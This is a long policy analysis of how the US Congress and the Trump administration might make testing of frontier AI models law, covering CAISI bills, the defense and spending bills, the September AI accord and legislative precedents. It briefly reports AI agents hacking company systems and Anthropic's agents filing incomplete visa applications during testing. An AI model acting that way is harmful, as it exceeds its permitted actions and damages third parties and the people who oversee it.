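The Senate can pass a bill in seconds if no senator objects. The leaders' staff first ask every senator's office whether it objects, and senators can use an objection to bargain for something else. This route suits H.R. 9363 or the Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act, which both let developers refuse tests. A mandate would be harder to pass this way, because the AI companies would need to persuade only one of the 100 senators to object.

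Even a voluntary bill could meet opposition in the Senate. A senator who wants federal law to override state AI laws might refuse to pass testing on its own, because its popularity could help win votes for a later deal that includes both. A senator who wants compulsory testing might fear that colleagues would be satisfied with a weak bill and not take up a stronger one. Either senator could object privately at first.

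Zoe Lofgren, the California Democrat likely to chair the House Science Committee, told FedScoop that members were still working to finish the committee's approved AI bills this year, and that she hoped to move them next year if they failed. FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* lists H.R. 9363 among them. She would lose little by waiting, since she will probably control the committee's schedule soon. Waiting may also get CAISI a better bill, because the present one authorizes only $20 million a year.

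### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

Congress has passed the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year for decades, so members try to attach other measures to it. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219–206. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a separate version in June, but the full Senate did not take it up because a cloture vote failed. Leaders of both chambers have since been negotiating a final text but had not released one by 4 December.

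In published summaries of the House and Senate defense bills, the AI provisions concern the Pentagon's own AI. The House bill would create a program to track AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, including ones that arise in testing. It would also speed up the approval of models for military use, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The Senate bill would set up a department-wide system for using AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. None of these summaries mentions CAISI or a requirement that commercial developers submit models before release. The summaries could have missed a short provision in bills this long, and negotiators can add text that neither version contained.

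They have done exactly that with chips. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that leaders have agreed to attach three bills on exports to China:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chip-making equipment.

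Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott gave the last required approval on 3 December. A provision on CAISI would presumably need similar approval from Brian Babin, whose House Science Committee backed H.R. 9363, and from Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee.

A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had kept a weaker chip measure out of the defense bill. The difference this time was the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who resigned in November after admitting an affair with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset and returned 11 days later with Trump's help. An opinion article in The Business Times, *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, adds that Republican leaders have a reason to write their own terms into law before Democrats take over.

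Republicans could apply the same reasoning to AI testing and offer a mild law now to prevent a stricter one later. But they need Democratic votes in the Senate, and Democrats who expect a majority in a month have little reason to accept mild terms.

Chip controls compete with a testing provision for the attention of the few people negotiating the defense bill and for the White House's tolerance. Eastland notes that administrations typically lobby for final changes at this stage. Leaders may not want another dispute over AI in a bill that already limits a company Trump has just defended. That would make compulsory testing much less likely to pass, but it would matter less for a permanent CAISI, which the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supported in January.

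Defense bills have included civilian AI policy before. The fiscal 2021 bill created the office of the National Cyber Director and directed NIST to develop guidance on AI risks. Trump vetoed that bill over unrelated provisions, and Congress overrode him by 322–87 in the House and 81–13 in the Senate. A testing provision in a defense bill can therefore survive a veto, even if it would not survive one alone, provided enough members want the rest of the bill.

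If the final text leaves out testing, supporters could try again with the next defense bill, which will probably reach a vote in late 2027. Compulsory review by the NSA would fit a defense bill better than most testing proposals would, because the NSA is part of the Pentagon and the armed services committees already oversee it.

### Spending bills

The defense bill authorizes programs but does not provide money for them. Even the Pentagon gets its money from a separate appropriations bill, which the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* puts at nearly $1.1 trillion. CAISI's money comes from the bill that funds the Commerce and Justice Departments and the science agencies.

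Government funding runs out after 11 December. The Ritz Herald reports that negotiators are discussing a stopgap of about three months, into late March. Stopgaps normally continue the previous year's amounts, so CAISI would stay at about $10 million a year until then. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that this is about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives. A March deadline would give the new Democratic majority an early chance to bargain, because the president needs Congress to keep the government open.

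Wiblin thinks more money for CAISI is the most obvious thing for supporters to seek in such a deal. The wording would matter too. Roll Call reports that Congress gave the office "up to" $10 million for fiscal 2026, which lets the department spend less, whereas "not less than" would set a minimum. Lofgren accuses the administration of withholding funds that Congress told agencies to use, so she wants Congress to be "more prescriptive on how money is spent".

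Appropriators can also attach conditions to the funding. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to the White House. The office has also stopped publishing its research. Congress could forbid the department to spend money on moving the staff, or require it to resume publishing. Such conditions normally expire with the year's funding, so supporters would have to get them passed again every year.

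A spending bill could in theory include compulsory testing too. House and Senate rules discourage new policy in these bills, but leaders can bypass those rules in a large package. In April 2024 Congress used such a package to require TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. Leaders of both parties had already agreed on that policy, but they haven't agreed on who should test AI models.

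### Budget reconciliation

Reconciliation lets the Senate pass certain budget bills with a simple majority. Both chambers first adopt a budget resolution that tells committees how much to change spending or revenue. The Senate then limits debate on the resulting bill to 20 hours, which prevents a filibuster, so 56 Democrats could pass it alone.

The Byrd rule limits what a budget reconciliation bill can contain. Any senator can object to a provision that doesn't change federal spending or revenue, or whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its real purpose. The Senate's nonpartisan parliamentarian advises on whether the objection is valid. If it is, supporters need 60 votes to keep the provision, the same number needed to end debate on an ordinary bill.

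Congress could use reconciliation to give CAISI $500 million over five years, because the provision's purpose is to spend money. It could perhaps also charge developers a fee to pay for testing. A requirement to submit models for testing would almost certainly not qualify, even with large fines attached, because the fines would be meant to make companies comply. The same goes for a power to block releases or a requirement to hire auditors.

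Drafters sometimes try to get around the Byrd rule by attaching a condition to money, as senators did in 2025 when they linked the freeze on state AI laws to broadband grants. For testing, they could offer a tax break on computing costs only to developers that submit their models to CAISI. It isn't clear that the parliamentarian would accept this, and a company competing closely with its rivals might give up the tax break rather than submit its models.

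Reconciliation would also let Democrats pass the bill without the votes of four Republican senators, but it would not solve their larger problem, which is that the president could veto the bill.

The table compares what the five routes could carry.

| Route | What it needs | Forms it could carry |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone bill | House majority, 60 senators and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers | Any of the five |
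| Unanimous consent | No objection in the Senate, usually a two-thirds vote in the House, and the president | A permanent CAISI; protection for developers that volunteer |
| Defense bill | Approval from party leaders and committee chairs, then the same votes as a standalone bill | A permanent CAISI and protection for volunteers most easily; compulsory NSA tests, blocking powers or private audits if leaders agree |
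| Spending bill | The same votes as a standalone bill | Money for CAISI and one-year conditions; any of the five if leaders attach a whole bill |
| Budget reconciliation | A majority in both chambers and the president | Money for CAISI, and perhaps fees; no mandate, blocking power or audit requirement |

### The committees in January

The House Democrats' steering committee recommends committee chairs, the whole caucus votes on them, and the House confirms the list when the new Congress opens. The Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) stresses that no chairmanship is official until then, but many of the likely names are known.

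Maria Cantwell is expected to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, where she could schedule a markup of her own framework for continuous federal testing. She has also sponsored the bill for a permanent, voluntary CAISI, so she could advance that first and leave the harder questions for later. Mark Warner may chair the Intelligence Committee. Bernie Sanders told NPR that he expects to introduce several AI bills next year (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*), but he is in line to chair the committee on health, education and labor, which doesn't oversee NIST.

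In the House, Lofgren named AI as one of her three legislative priorities, along with quantum technology and fusion, but she warned that politics might make AI legislation harder to pass. Her committee can approve a bill on CAISI quickly. The FRONTIER Act and the NSA review bill depend more on the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Frank Pallone of New Jersey has been the senior Democrat in this Congress. Josh Gottheimer, who sponsored the NSA bill, wants the House to begin with national security and critical infrastructure, according to MeriTalk. If the committees agree, his bill would be among the first considered.

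Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as leader on 1 December, will control the Senate floor. His spokeswoman promised that Democrats would "hit the ground running in January" with an ambitious AI agenda, though she didn't say whether it would include compulsory testing.

Investigations may start sooner than bills. Democrats will gain the power to issue subpoenas, and according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*, they can hold hearings even if legislation stalls or Trump vetoes it. Wiblin suggests asking companies under oath which models they are training, how much computing power they are using, and whether they have hidden embarrassing safety tests. A committee can demand the results of tests a company has already run, but it can't make the company submit a new model to CAISI.

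A planned investigation of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could complicate a testing bill. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, has promised to investigate what he calls "corrupt abuse of power" by Lutnick and his department over Nvidia. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the promise among Democrats' plans. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's model. Democrats may hesitate to give Lutnick that power, or may prefer to give it to an agency he doesn't run.

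### The dispute over an AI committee

Some Democrats want to give AI its own committee. In *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, Keith (2026) reported in September that Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico wanted a dedicated panel to coordinate policy. John Hickenlooper made a similar proposal after the election, complaining of "a perception that we haven't done anything". Chris Van Hollen preferred a joint House-Senate committee.

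Supporters of a single AI committee want to solve a real problem, as the splitting of the Great American AI Act showed. One committee could negotiate testing, audits and preemption together, and its members would learn the subject.

Select committees often cannot send bills to the floor. The House committee on competition with China, for example, investigates and makes recommendations but leaves legislation to other committees. An AI committee of that kind would add hearings, and a bill would still have to go through all the existing committees. It could shorten the process only if the chamber gave it authority over bills, which the chairs of other committees would have to give up.

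Leading members of Congress have shown little interest in creating a select committee on AI. Jeffries declined in October to rule one out, but some incoming House chairs have since lobbied against it, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. In the Senate, Ron Wyden wants to see the specifics, and Sanders didn't immediately endorse the idea. Cruz said that taking AI away from the existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV. Schumer hasn't taken a public position. A bill on CAISI would probably move faster through Cantwell's and Lofgren's committees than through a new one that first had to hire staff and settle its powers.

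House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, chaired by Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. It began with more than two dozen members from both parties. The chairs plan to help write and advance AI bills, and to use members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened after an AI incident. The caucus has no formal powers, so it can't hold a markup or issue a subpoena, but it could help sponsors find Republican votes. Overriding a veto would take 31 House Republicans.

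## The White House position

Any testing bill that passes Congress will go to President Trump, who accepts government testing of AI models but has so far refused to make companies submit them. During 2026 his administration responded to calls for binding rules with an executive order in June, an accord with company leaders in September and a task force in October, none of which requires developers to hand over a model. How officials arrived at these measures gives some idea of what Trump would sign.

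### From "FDA for AI" to 30 voluntary days

*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that in the spring, some administration officials publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI". The reference to the Food and Drug Administration suggested a mandatory review. The draft order in May ruled out mandatory review, in much the same words as the final order. The draft let developers give the government a covered model for up to 90 days before sharing it with trusted partners.

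Some in the industry thought even a voluntary 90 days was too long and pushed for 14, according to BGR (2026), a lobbying firm. The White House invited AI executives to the Oval Office for a signing on 21 May. The night before, Lennett writes, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, pressed the White House to drop the draft, which Sacks reportedly called "just something doomers wanted". Trump called off the signing hours beforehand, saying he didn't want a regulatory "blocker" to get in the way of the American lead over China.

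Twelve days later he signed a nearly identical order in private. The new version cut the 90-day period to 30 days and had NIST consult through the Secretary of Commerce. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the shorter period a minor win for the industry. He thought Sacks might have won the battle over timing but "lost the war".

The cut from 90 days to 30 had little legal effect, because both numbers were maximums. But a few well-connected people had temporarily stopped a scheme that imposed no obligations on them. They would presumably try harder to stop a bill with fines, and they would need to persuade only Trump to get a veto. However, the officials who wanted the order got most of it within two weeks, so this kind of pressure can weaken a measure without preventing it.

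Senator Bernie Sanders dismissed the order as voluntary and nearly useless. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the opposite complaint, calling the order's voluntarism a "continuing fiction" and arguing that such open-ended orders give officials more ways to control developers. Ten days after the signing, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic, which showed that officials could put heavy pressure on a developer without a testing law. Trump seems to object less to giving orders to a particular company than to general rules written by Congress.

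### The accord of 29 September

By mid-September the heads of leading AI companies were asking for regulation, and the Associated Press's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. Two weeks later Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

The idea for the accord came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for Xi Jinping, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support for it. Two people familiar with the meeting told Politico that administration officials also helped shape the text. Johnson favors self-regulation and Meta had announced no testing agreement with CAISI, so it isn't surprising that the accord left out federal testing.

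Zuckerberg, Huang, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the accord. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch that day but did not sign. Microsoft has had an agreement with CAISI since May, so a company can accept federal testing without signing the accord, or do the reverse.

The signatories committed their companies to four "layers of controls and audits":

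- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
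- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

A company could keep all of these promises without showing a model to CAISI or the NSA. The auditor assesses only whether the company's controls work as the company itself intends. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord includes no common auditor or single testing method. The accord also sets no level of danger at which a company must hold a model back.

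Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, "almost like a constitution". A court would find little in it to enforce. Congress did not pass it, no agency issued it as a regulation, and it contains no penalties. Words such as "robust" give a judge no standard to apply. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public, and has done so against firms that broke published privacy promises. The FTC might bring a similar case against a company that announced an audit and never held one, but probably not against one that held a superficial audit.

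NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps. Even Amodei, who signed the accord, said how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the public should put so much faith in self-policing after the summer's hacking incidents.

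The accord originally had no timetable either, but the administration has since negotiated one. On 3 December members of its AI task force met the six companies, which agreed to form the internal teams and hire the external auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the same day. Legislation would be much slower, since the licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act could hardly start work before the middle of 2028. But if a company misses a date, the White House can only complain or turn to powers it already has for other purposes. None of the announced dates is for publishing the auditors' findings.

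### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force on AI policy. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. The three vice chairs are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Sacks, who helped stop the May draft, takes part from outside the government.

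The task force has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The deadline is 1 February 2027 if the 120 days began with the announcement. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, counts from 15 October, when the members adopted their charter, which makes the deadline 12 February. By either date, Democrats will have controlled Congress for about a month and will probably have their own bills ready.

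According to press accounts of the charter collected by Hindustan Times, the report should cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. A recommendation on testing could fall under "standards for advanced models". The charter is more specific about incidents, and the report is to consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around their safeguards.

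At the first meeting, the members commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's outside science advisers, including a part on "model control and accountability". The White House said they discussed no new laws or rules, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Michael took charge of building a system for companies to report incidents, and Clayton and Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, took charge of the working group on the accord.

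The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November to coordinate its AI cases and work with Clayton's group. Its lawyers will also advise on legislation that promotes AI "without burdensome regulation", according to the founding memorandum, quoted in *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (Bracewell, 2026). Officials given that instruction are unlikely to recommend compulsory testing unprompted.

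Democrats with their own testing bills were unimpressed by the initiative. Lori Trahan told CNN that it lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress, and Josh Gottheimer wondered whether it was a public relations exercise. Trahan's concern about durability is reasonable, because Trump can dissolve the task force at any time and his successor can ignore its recommendations.

### Trump on guardrails, Clayton on reporting

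On the day he signed the accord, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails". "I will never stifle the growth" of the technology, he said. He usually cites competition with China as the reason. "You're going to have a winner, or you're going to have a loser", he told technology executives in September, in a clip McQue used in her NPR report.

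Less than three weeks later, Clayton sounded more like a regulator. In an interview on 17 October, he said the public wants to know that "the government is the cop on the beat" and is "requiring" AI companies to deal with any harms. MeriTalk (2026) reports that the task force was considering mandatory incident reporting. To explain why, Clayton cited Anthropic's AI agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing between May and August. He said of products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible."

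Trump and Clayton may not disagree much. A company can file an incident report without delaying a product, so a reporting rule doesn't conflict with Trump's concern about losing the lead. Clayton also said he didn't want to hold developers back. He expects oversight to develop through dialogue, and offers the SEC and the Federal Reserve as models of risk management. But the Federal Reserve's examiners can also inspect a bank's books without the bank's consent. If Clayton meant to include that kind of power, his approach would come close to the SAFE AI Act's plan to place government evaluators inside AI companies, though he seems to have had the dialogue in mind.

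Reporting also differs from testing because companies report an incident after something has gone wrong, while testers try to find out beforehand what a model could do. If a developer discovered that its new model was very good at breaking into software, a reporting law would not require it to tell the government until the model broke in somewhere, unless the law counted the discovery itself as an incident. The government might not learn of the danger until someone had been harmed.

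A general duty to report would probably need an act of Congress. President Biden acted without one in 2023, using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law on industrial supply, to order developers to report large training runs and the results of their own safety tests. Trump revoked that binding order on his first day back in office, when models were less capable than they are now.

### Do voluntary arrangements delay a law or prepare one?

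The administration may be offering voluntary measures to take the pressure off Congress. The timing of the accord fits this interpretation. Two weeks before it, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on compulsory testing, and several company heads wanted a law. Republicans who would rather not vote on one can now tell constituents that outside auditors start work at the end of December. The accord hasn't deterred Democrats, who produced two more bills in the first week of December. But they need Republican votes in the Senate, so the accord could help block a law even if it reassures only a few senators.

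Voluntary arrangements may instead put in place what a later law will need. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and Senator Thom Tillis had suggested the same sequence. By the time Congress acts, the companies will have auditors and board committees, and Michael's office may have a working definition of an incident. The auditing firms will want to keep their clients, which gives them a reason to support a law requiring audits. Cooksey noted that the industry feared this kind of shift from voluntary to mandatory when it fought the June order.

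This second reading is more convincing for audits and incident reports than for federal testing, because the accord doesn't give CAISI more work, staff or access to models. A testing law could use the NSA's benchmark for cyber capabilities, which the June order created, but most members of Congress can't easily codify a process that is still secret.

For the next few months, the measures seem more likely to delay compulsory testing than to advance it. That could change if the first audits reveal serious problems and Congress hears about them. If the companies keep the findings private, legislators will have little evidence on which to base a law, but will still have the audits as a reason to wait.

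### What Trump might sign

The White House does not seem to have publicly endorsed any of the testing bills or threatened to veto one by name. This silence is weak evidence of its position, because administrations usually publish a formal position when a bill is about to reach the floor, and none of these bills has reached that stage. Officials' statements and actions on each kind of measure are a better guide.

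| Measure | Evidence from the administration | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| A permanent CAISI | Science adviser Michael Kratsios supported it in January, with a focus on technical standards | Signature |
| Compulsory incident reports | Clayton's task force is considering them | Depends on its report in February |
| Compulsory private audits | Trump signed an accord that promises audits and allows for a later law | Uncertain |
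| Compulsory federal testing | Trump called off even a voluntary 90-day draft, and his final order disclaims any preclearance requirement | Veto, unless it comes with something he wants |
| Power to block a release | Officials restricted Anthropic's models, but Trump opposes permits for new ones | Probably a veto |

Kratsios's support isn't an endorsement of H.R. 9363, because that bill would require CAISI to evaluate models as well as write standards. That difference alone probably wouldn't cause a veto.

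Before the midterms Trump also said that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. He meant that he would refuse any legislation led by Democrats, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026). Taken literally, the vow would cover a bill to make CAISI permanent if Congress passed it after 3 January. Giella thinks Trump may have to reconsider on AI, one of the few subjects with support in both parties. Sanders also thinks Trump could be persuaded, because "he changes his mind every day". Trump did change his mind in May and June, but the scheme remained voluntary each time.

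The power to block a release is a special case because the administration has already used something like it. The FRONTIER Act would give Trump's commerce secretary clear legal authority to block releases through emergency orders, but Trump would lose some freedom to improvise with other laws. Judging by the administration's actions in June, he may value that freedom more than the new authority.

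Trump has asked Congress since March for a law that overrides state AI rules, and he might accept requirements he dislikes to get one. Trahan's November outline would leave stricter state laws in force, which would remove the main incentive Congress could offer him to sign.

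## Past cases and forecasts

Congress has had to decide several times whether to turn a voluntary or temporary safety arrangement into law. In cybersecurity, it wrote one arrangement into statute but kept it voluntary, and replaced another with a legal duty. It let a compulsory program for chemical plants expire, and it never passed a law on genetic engineering research, although both chambers had bills. Testing bills now face some of the same obstacles, including disputes over local rules and limited Senate floor time.

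### Recombinant DNA, 1976–78

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued safety guidelines for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genetic material from different organisms. Researchers themselves had warned that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. NIH could cut off grants to a university that ignored the guidelines, but it could not penalize a drug company that funded its own research in this way. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, reports that other federal agencies adopted the guidelines and most companies complied voluntarily.

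Legislators tried to bring private research under the same rules. Zimmerman's *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a House subcommittee paper, described one bill as a two-year interim measure that would apply the guidelines' safety requirements to all such research, whoever paid for it. A House committee approved a version, but the House and Senate bills differed on preemption. The House bill would have overridden stricter local rules, while Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have let local governments keep them. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* suggested that Kennedy's stand was one reason for the confusion in Congress, and reported that a House chairman had asked a Harvard lobbyist to write a new bill. Harvard had an interest in the legislation because the city of Cambridge had halted some of Harvard's experiments in 1976.

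By the spring of 1977, several of the scientists who had first urged caution thought they had greatly overstated the danger, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. In June, 137 delegates at a scientific conference signed a letter opposing Kennedy's bill. Sullivan found in *Legislative the Laboratories* that researchers also feared a federal law would let states and cities impose harsher limits or ban the work. AI companies have the same worry about a federal law that sets only minimum standards.

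NIH revised its recombinant DNA guidelines itself, without a statute, and in 1982 there was still no law backing them.

This case is the closest structural match to CAISI's testing, because a science agency set the terms and companies followed them voluntarily. But geneticists grew less worried as they learned more and had no serious accident, while AI models have already broken into real companies' systems and some of the leading developers now want a law. The case suggests that a voluntary arrangement can last for years if nothing goes wrong, though it is a poor guide to what Congress does after an accident.

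### The NIST Cybersecurity Framework, 2014

In February 2013 President Obama ordered NIST to develop a voluntary framework of cybersecurity practices for companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids. The year before, the Senate had failed to end debate on a broader cybersecurity bill. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2013 Cybersecurity Executive Order* (2014) noted that the order gave agencies no new regulatory power, and that some observers thought it might make a bill less likely. Critics of Trump's accord with the AI companies suspect that it might also make a bill less likely.

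Both chambers of Congress approved a modest bill, the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act, on 11 December 2014, and Obama signed it a week later (Hoar, 2014, *Congress Confirms NIST's Role in Cybersecurity*). The law firm Hunton wrote in *Congress Passes Four Cybersecurity Bills* (2014) that the act "essentially codifies" the process NIST had already begun, and that the process remained voluntary.

The timing of *Public Law 113–274* (2014) is encouraging for supporters of a permanent CAISI. Congress passed it in a lame-duck session after an election in which the president's party had lost the Senate, much like December 2026. The bill was also easy to accept because it created no regulatory authority and authorized no additional money. It barred federal, state, tribal and local agencies from regulating companies using information those companies had shared with NIST for this work. H.R. 9363 contains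 nearly the same ban, which its drafters may have copied.

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework is a good precedent for a bill that establishes CAISI but a weak one for a bill that makes testing compulsory. A company can apply the framework without showing anyone its products, whereas CAISI needs access to a model to test it. Codifying the framework also didn't lead to a general mandate. Trump required federal agencies to use it in 2017, but private companies can still ignore it unless another rule requires them to use it. Compulsory testing may therefore not follow for a long time after CAISI becomes permanent, even though some supporters see a permanent CAISI as a first step toward it.

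### Cyber incident reports, 2022

For years, most American companies could choose whether to report cyberattacks to the federal government. In late 2020, the public learned that Russian spies had got into federal agencies' networks through updates to SolarWinds software. In May 2021, a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline caused fuel shortages along the East Coast. Supporters of mandatory reporting failed to get it into that year's defense bill, but Congress included it in a large spending package three months later, and President Biden signed it on 15 March 2022.

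The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act requires companies to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). But the duty takes effect only when CISA finishes the detailed rule. A law firm's alert, *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), puts the deadline for the rule in fall 2025, which CISA missed. After a funding lapse at its parent department, CISA held further town halls in June 2026 and expected to finish in September. On 4 September, Fein, Skeath and Leslie wrote only that the rule "may finally be taking shape" (*CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026).

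Part of the difficulty is deciding which incidents companies must report. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that reportable incidents still had no settled definition four years after the act passed, and expected similar trouble with the phrase "critical safety incident" in AI proposals. The FRONTIER Act also uses that phrase.

This case is a good precedent for the incident reports that Jay Clayton's task force is considering. It is a weaker but still fair precedent for compulsory testing, because attacks created demand for the law and it got enough votes by being part of a must-pass bill. But an incident report doesn't delay a product, so companies had less to lose. The Hugging Face breach also affected far fewer voters than a gasoline shortage does.

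If a testing mandate became law in June 2027 and its rule took as long, the rule would still be unfinished in November 2031. Congress can reduce that risk by putting the main duty in the statute. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill does so by banning deployment of a model whose developer won't take part in the testing program. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill leaves more to Commerce Department rules, so it is more exposed to delay.

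### Chemical plant security, 2023

A mandatory program can also end without a vote to abolish it. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which Congress first authorized in a 2006 spending law, required high-risk plants to assess their vulnerabilities, install defenses and admit federal inspectors. Congress had extended the program four times with support from both parties before it expired, according to HSToday's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess*.

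In July 2023 the House voted 409–1 to extend the CFATS chemical security program for two years. A motion to consider the House bill failed in the Senate on 26 July after an objection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, was the senator who objected. The next day the Senate passed the annual defense bill 86–11 and left for the summer, and the program's authority ran out. Four months later Murray, the CISA official in charge, wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that the country had no regulatory program for chemical security for the first time in 15 years.

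The chemical program resembles a testing mandate more than CAISI, since government inspectors could enter a plant without the owner's consent. Its history is also a reason not to treat the 29–0 committee vote for H.R. 9363 as strong evidence that the bill will become law. Almost the whole House had supported the chemical program, but one senator could stop it because the Senate had no time left for a debate.

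Several AI bills would expire too. H.R. 9363 would lapse after five years and the Hawley-Blumenthal program after seven. Expiry would do much less damage to a voluntary scheme than to a mandate. The Commerce Department could keep running CAISI and testing models by agreement after H.R. 9363 lapsed, as it does now, whereas developers could stop sending their models the day after a mandate ended.

### The 2023 commitments and Executive Order 14110

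In the most recent American precedent, seven of the same companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the Biden White House in July 2023 that internal and outside experts would test their models before release. They faced no penalty if they broke the promise. In October, Biden added a binding reporting duty for training runs above 10^26 operations in Executive Order 14110.

The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* warned that the next administration might overturn the reporting duty. Trump did so on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden imposed it. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule for regular reports in September 2024 but had not finished it.

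The voluntary testing agreements of August 2024 lasted longer than the compulsory reports. Developers got useful advice from them, and the new administration could rename the testing office and change its priorities without defending a regulation it disliked. Congress could have established the office in law in 2024, when a Senate committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, but it let the bill lapse. These events are the best evidence that a president's order is a weak substitute for a law, even when the order is binding. They are less useful for judging whether a law will pass, since Congress never voted on the reporting duty.

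### Britain's missing bill

Britain's experience suggests that American legislative procedure is only part of what makes such testing hard to write into law. The Labour Party won a large majority in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which set out the new government's legislative plans, mentioned requirements for those developers but didn't name a bill, and the government has not introduced one. Its AI Security Institute still tests models by agreement with developers.

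A British prime minister with a majority faces no filibuster or presidential veto, so the government could have passed a bill if it had wanted one badly enough. Ministers were trying to attract investment from AI companies and reportedly didn't want to move ahead of the Trump administration. Voluntary testing also made it easier to wait, because the government was already getting access to the models.

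*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding American proposals had not gained much support, while modest ones that match what companies already do had become law. The 2014 cybersecurity act was a modest law of this kind, and a law establishing a permanent CAISI with voluntary agreements would be too.

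### How often bills become law

Most bills fail, whatever their subject. Congress enacted 274 of the roughly 16,000 bills introduced in 2023–24, or less than 2%. Bills approved by a committee do much better. In a typical Congress of the early 2010s, about 15% of bills got through committee and about 3% became law, which implies that roughly one in five bills that got through committee became law.

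That would give H.R. 9363 about a 20% chance of becoming law before considering anything else about it. The unanimous vote, the low cost and Michael Kratsios's support for codifying CAISI raise that chance. Congress has only a few weeks left, which lowers it, though Congress often passes many minor bills in those weeks. The same rough rate would apply to the other AI bills that had cleared House committees by September, but most bills that require testing or audits have not reached that point.

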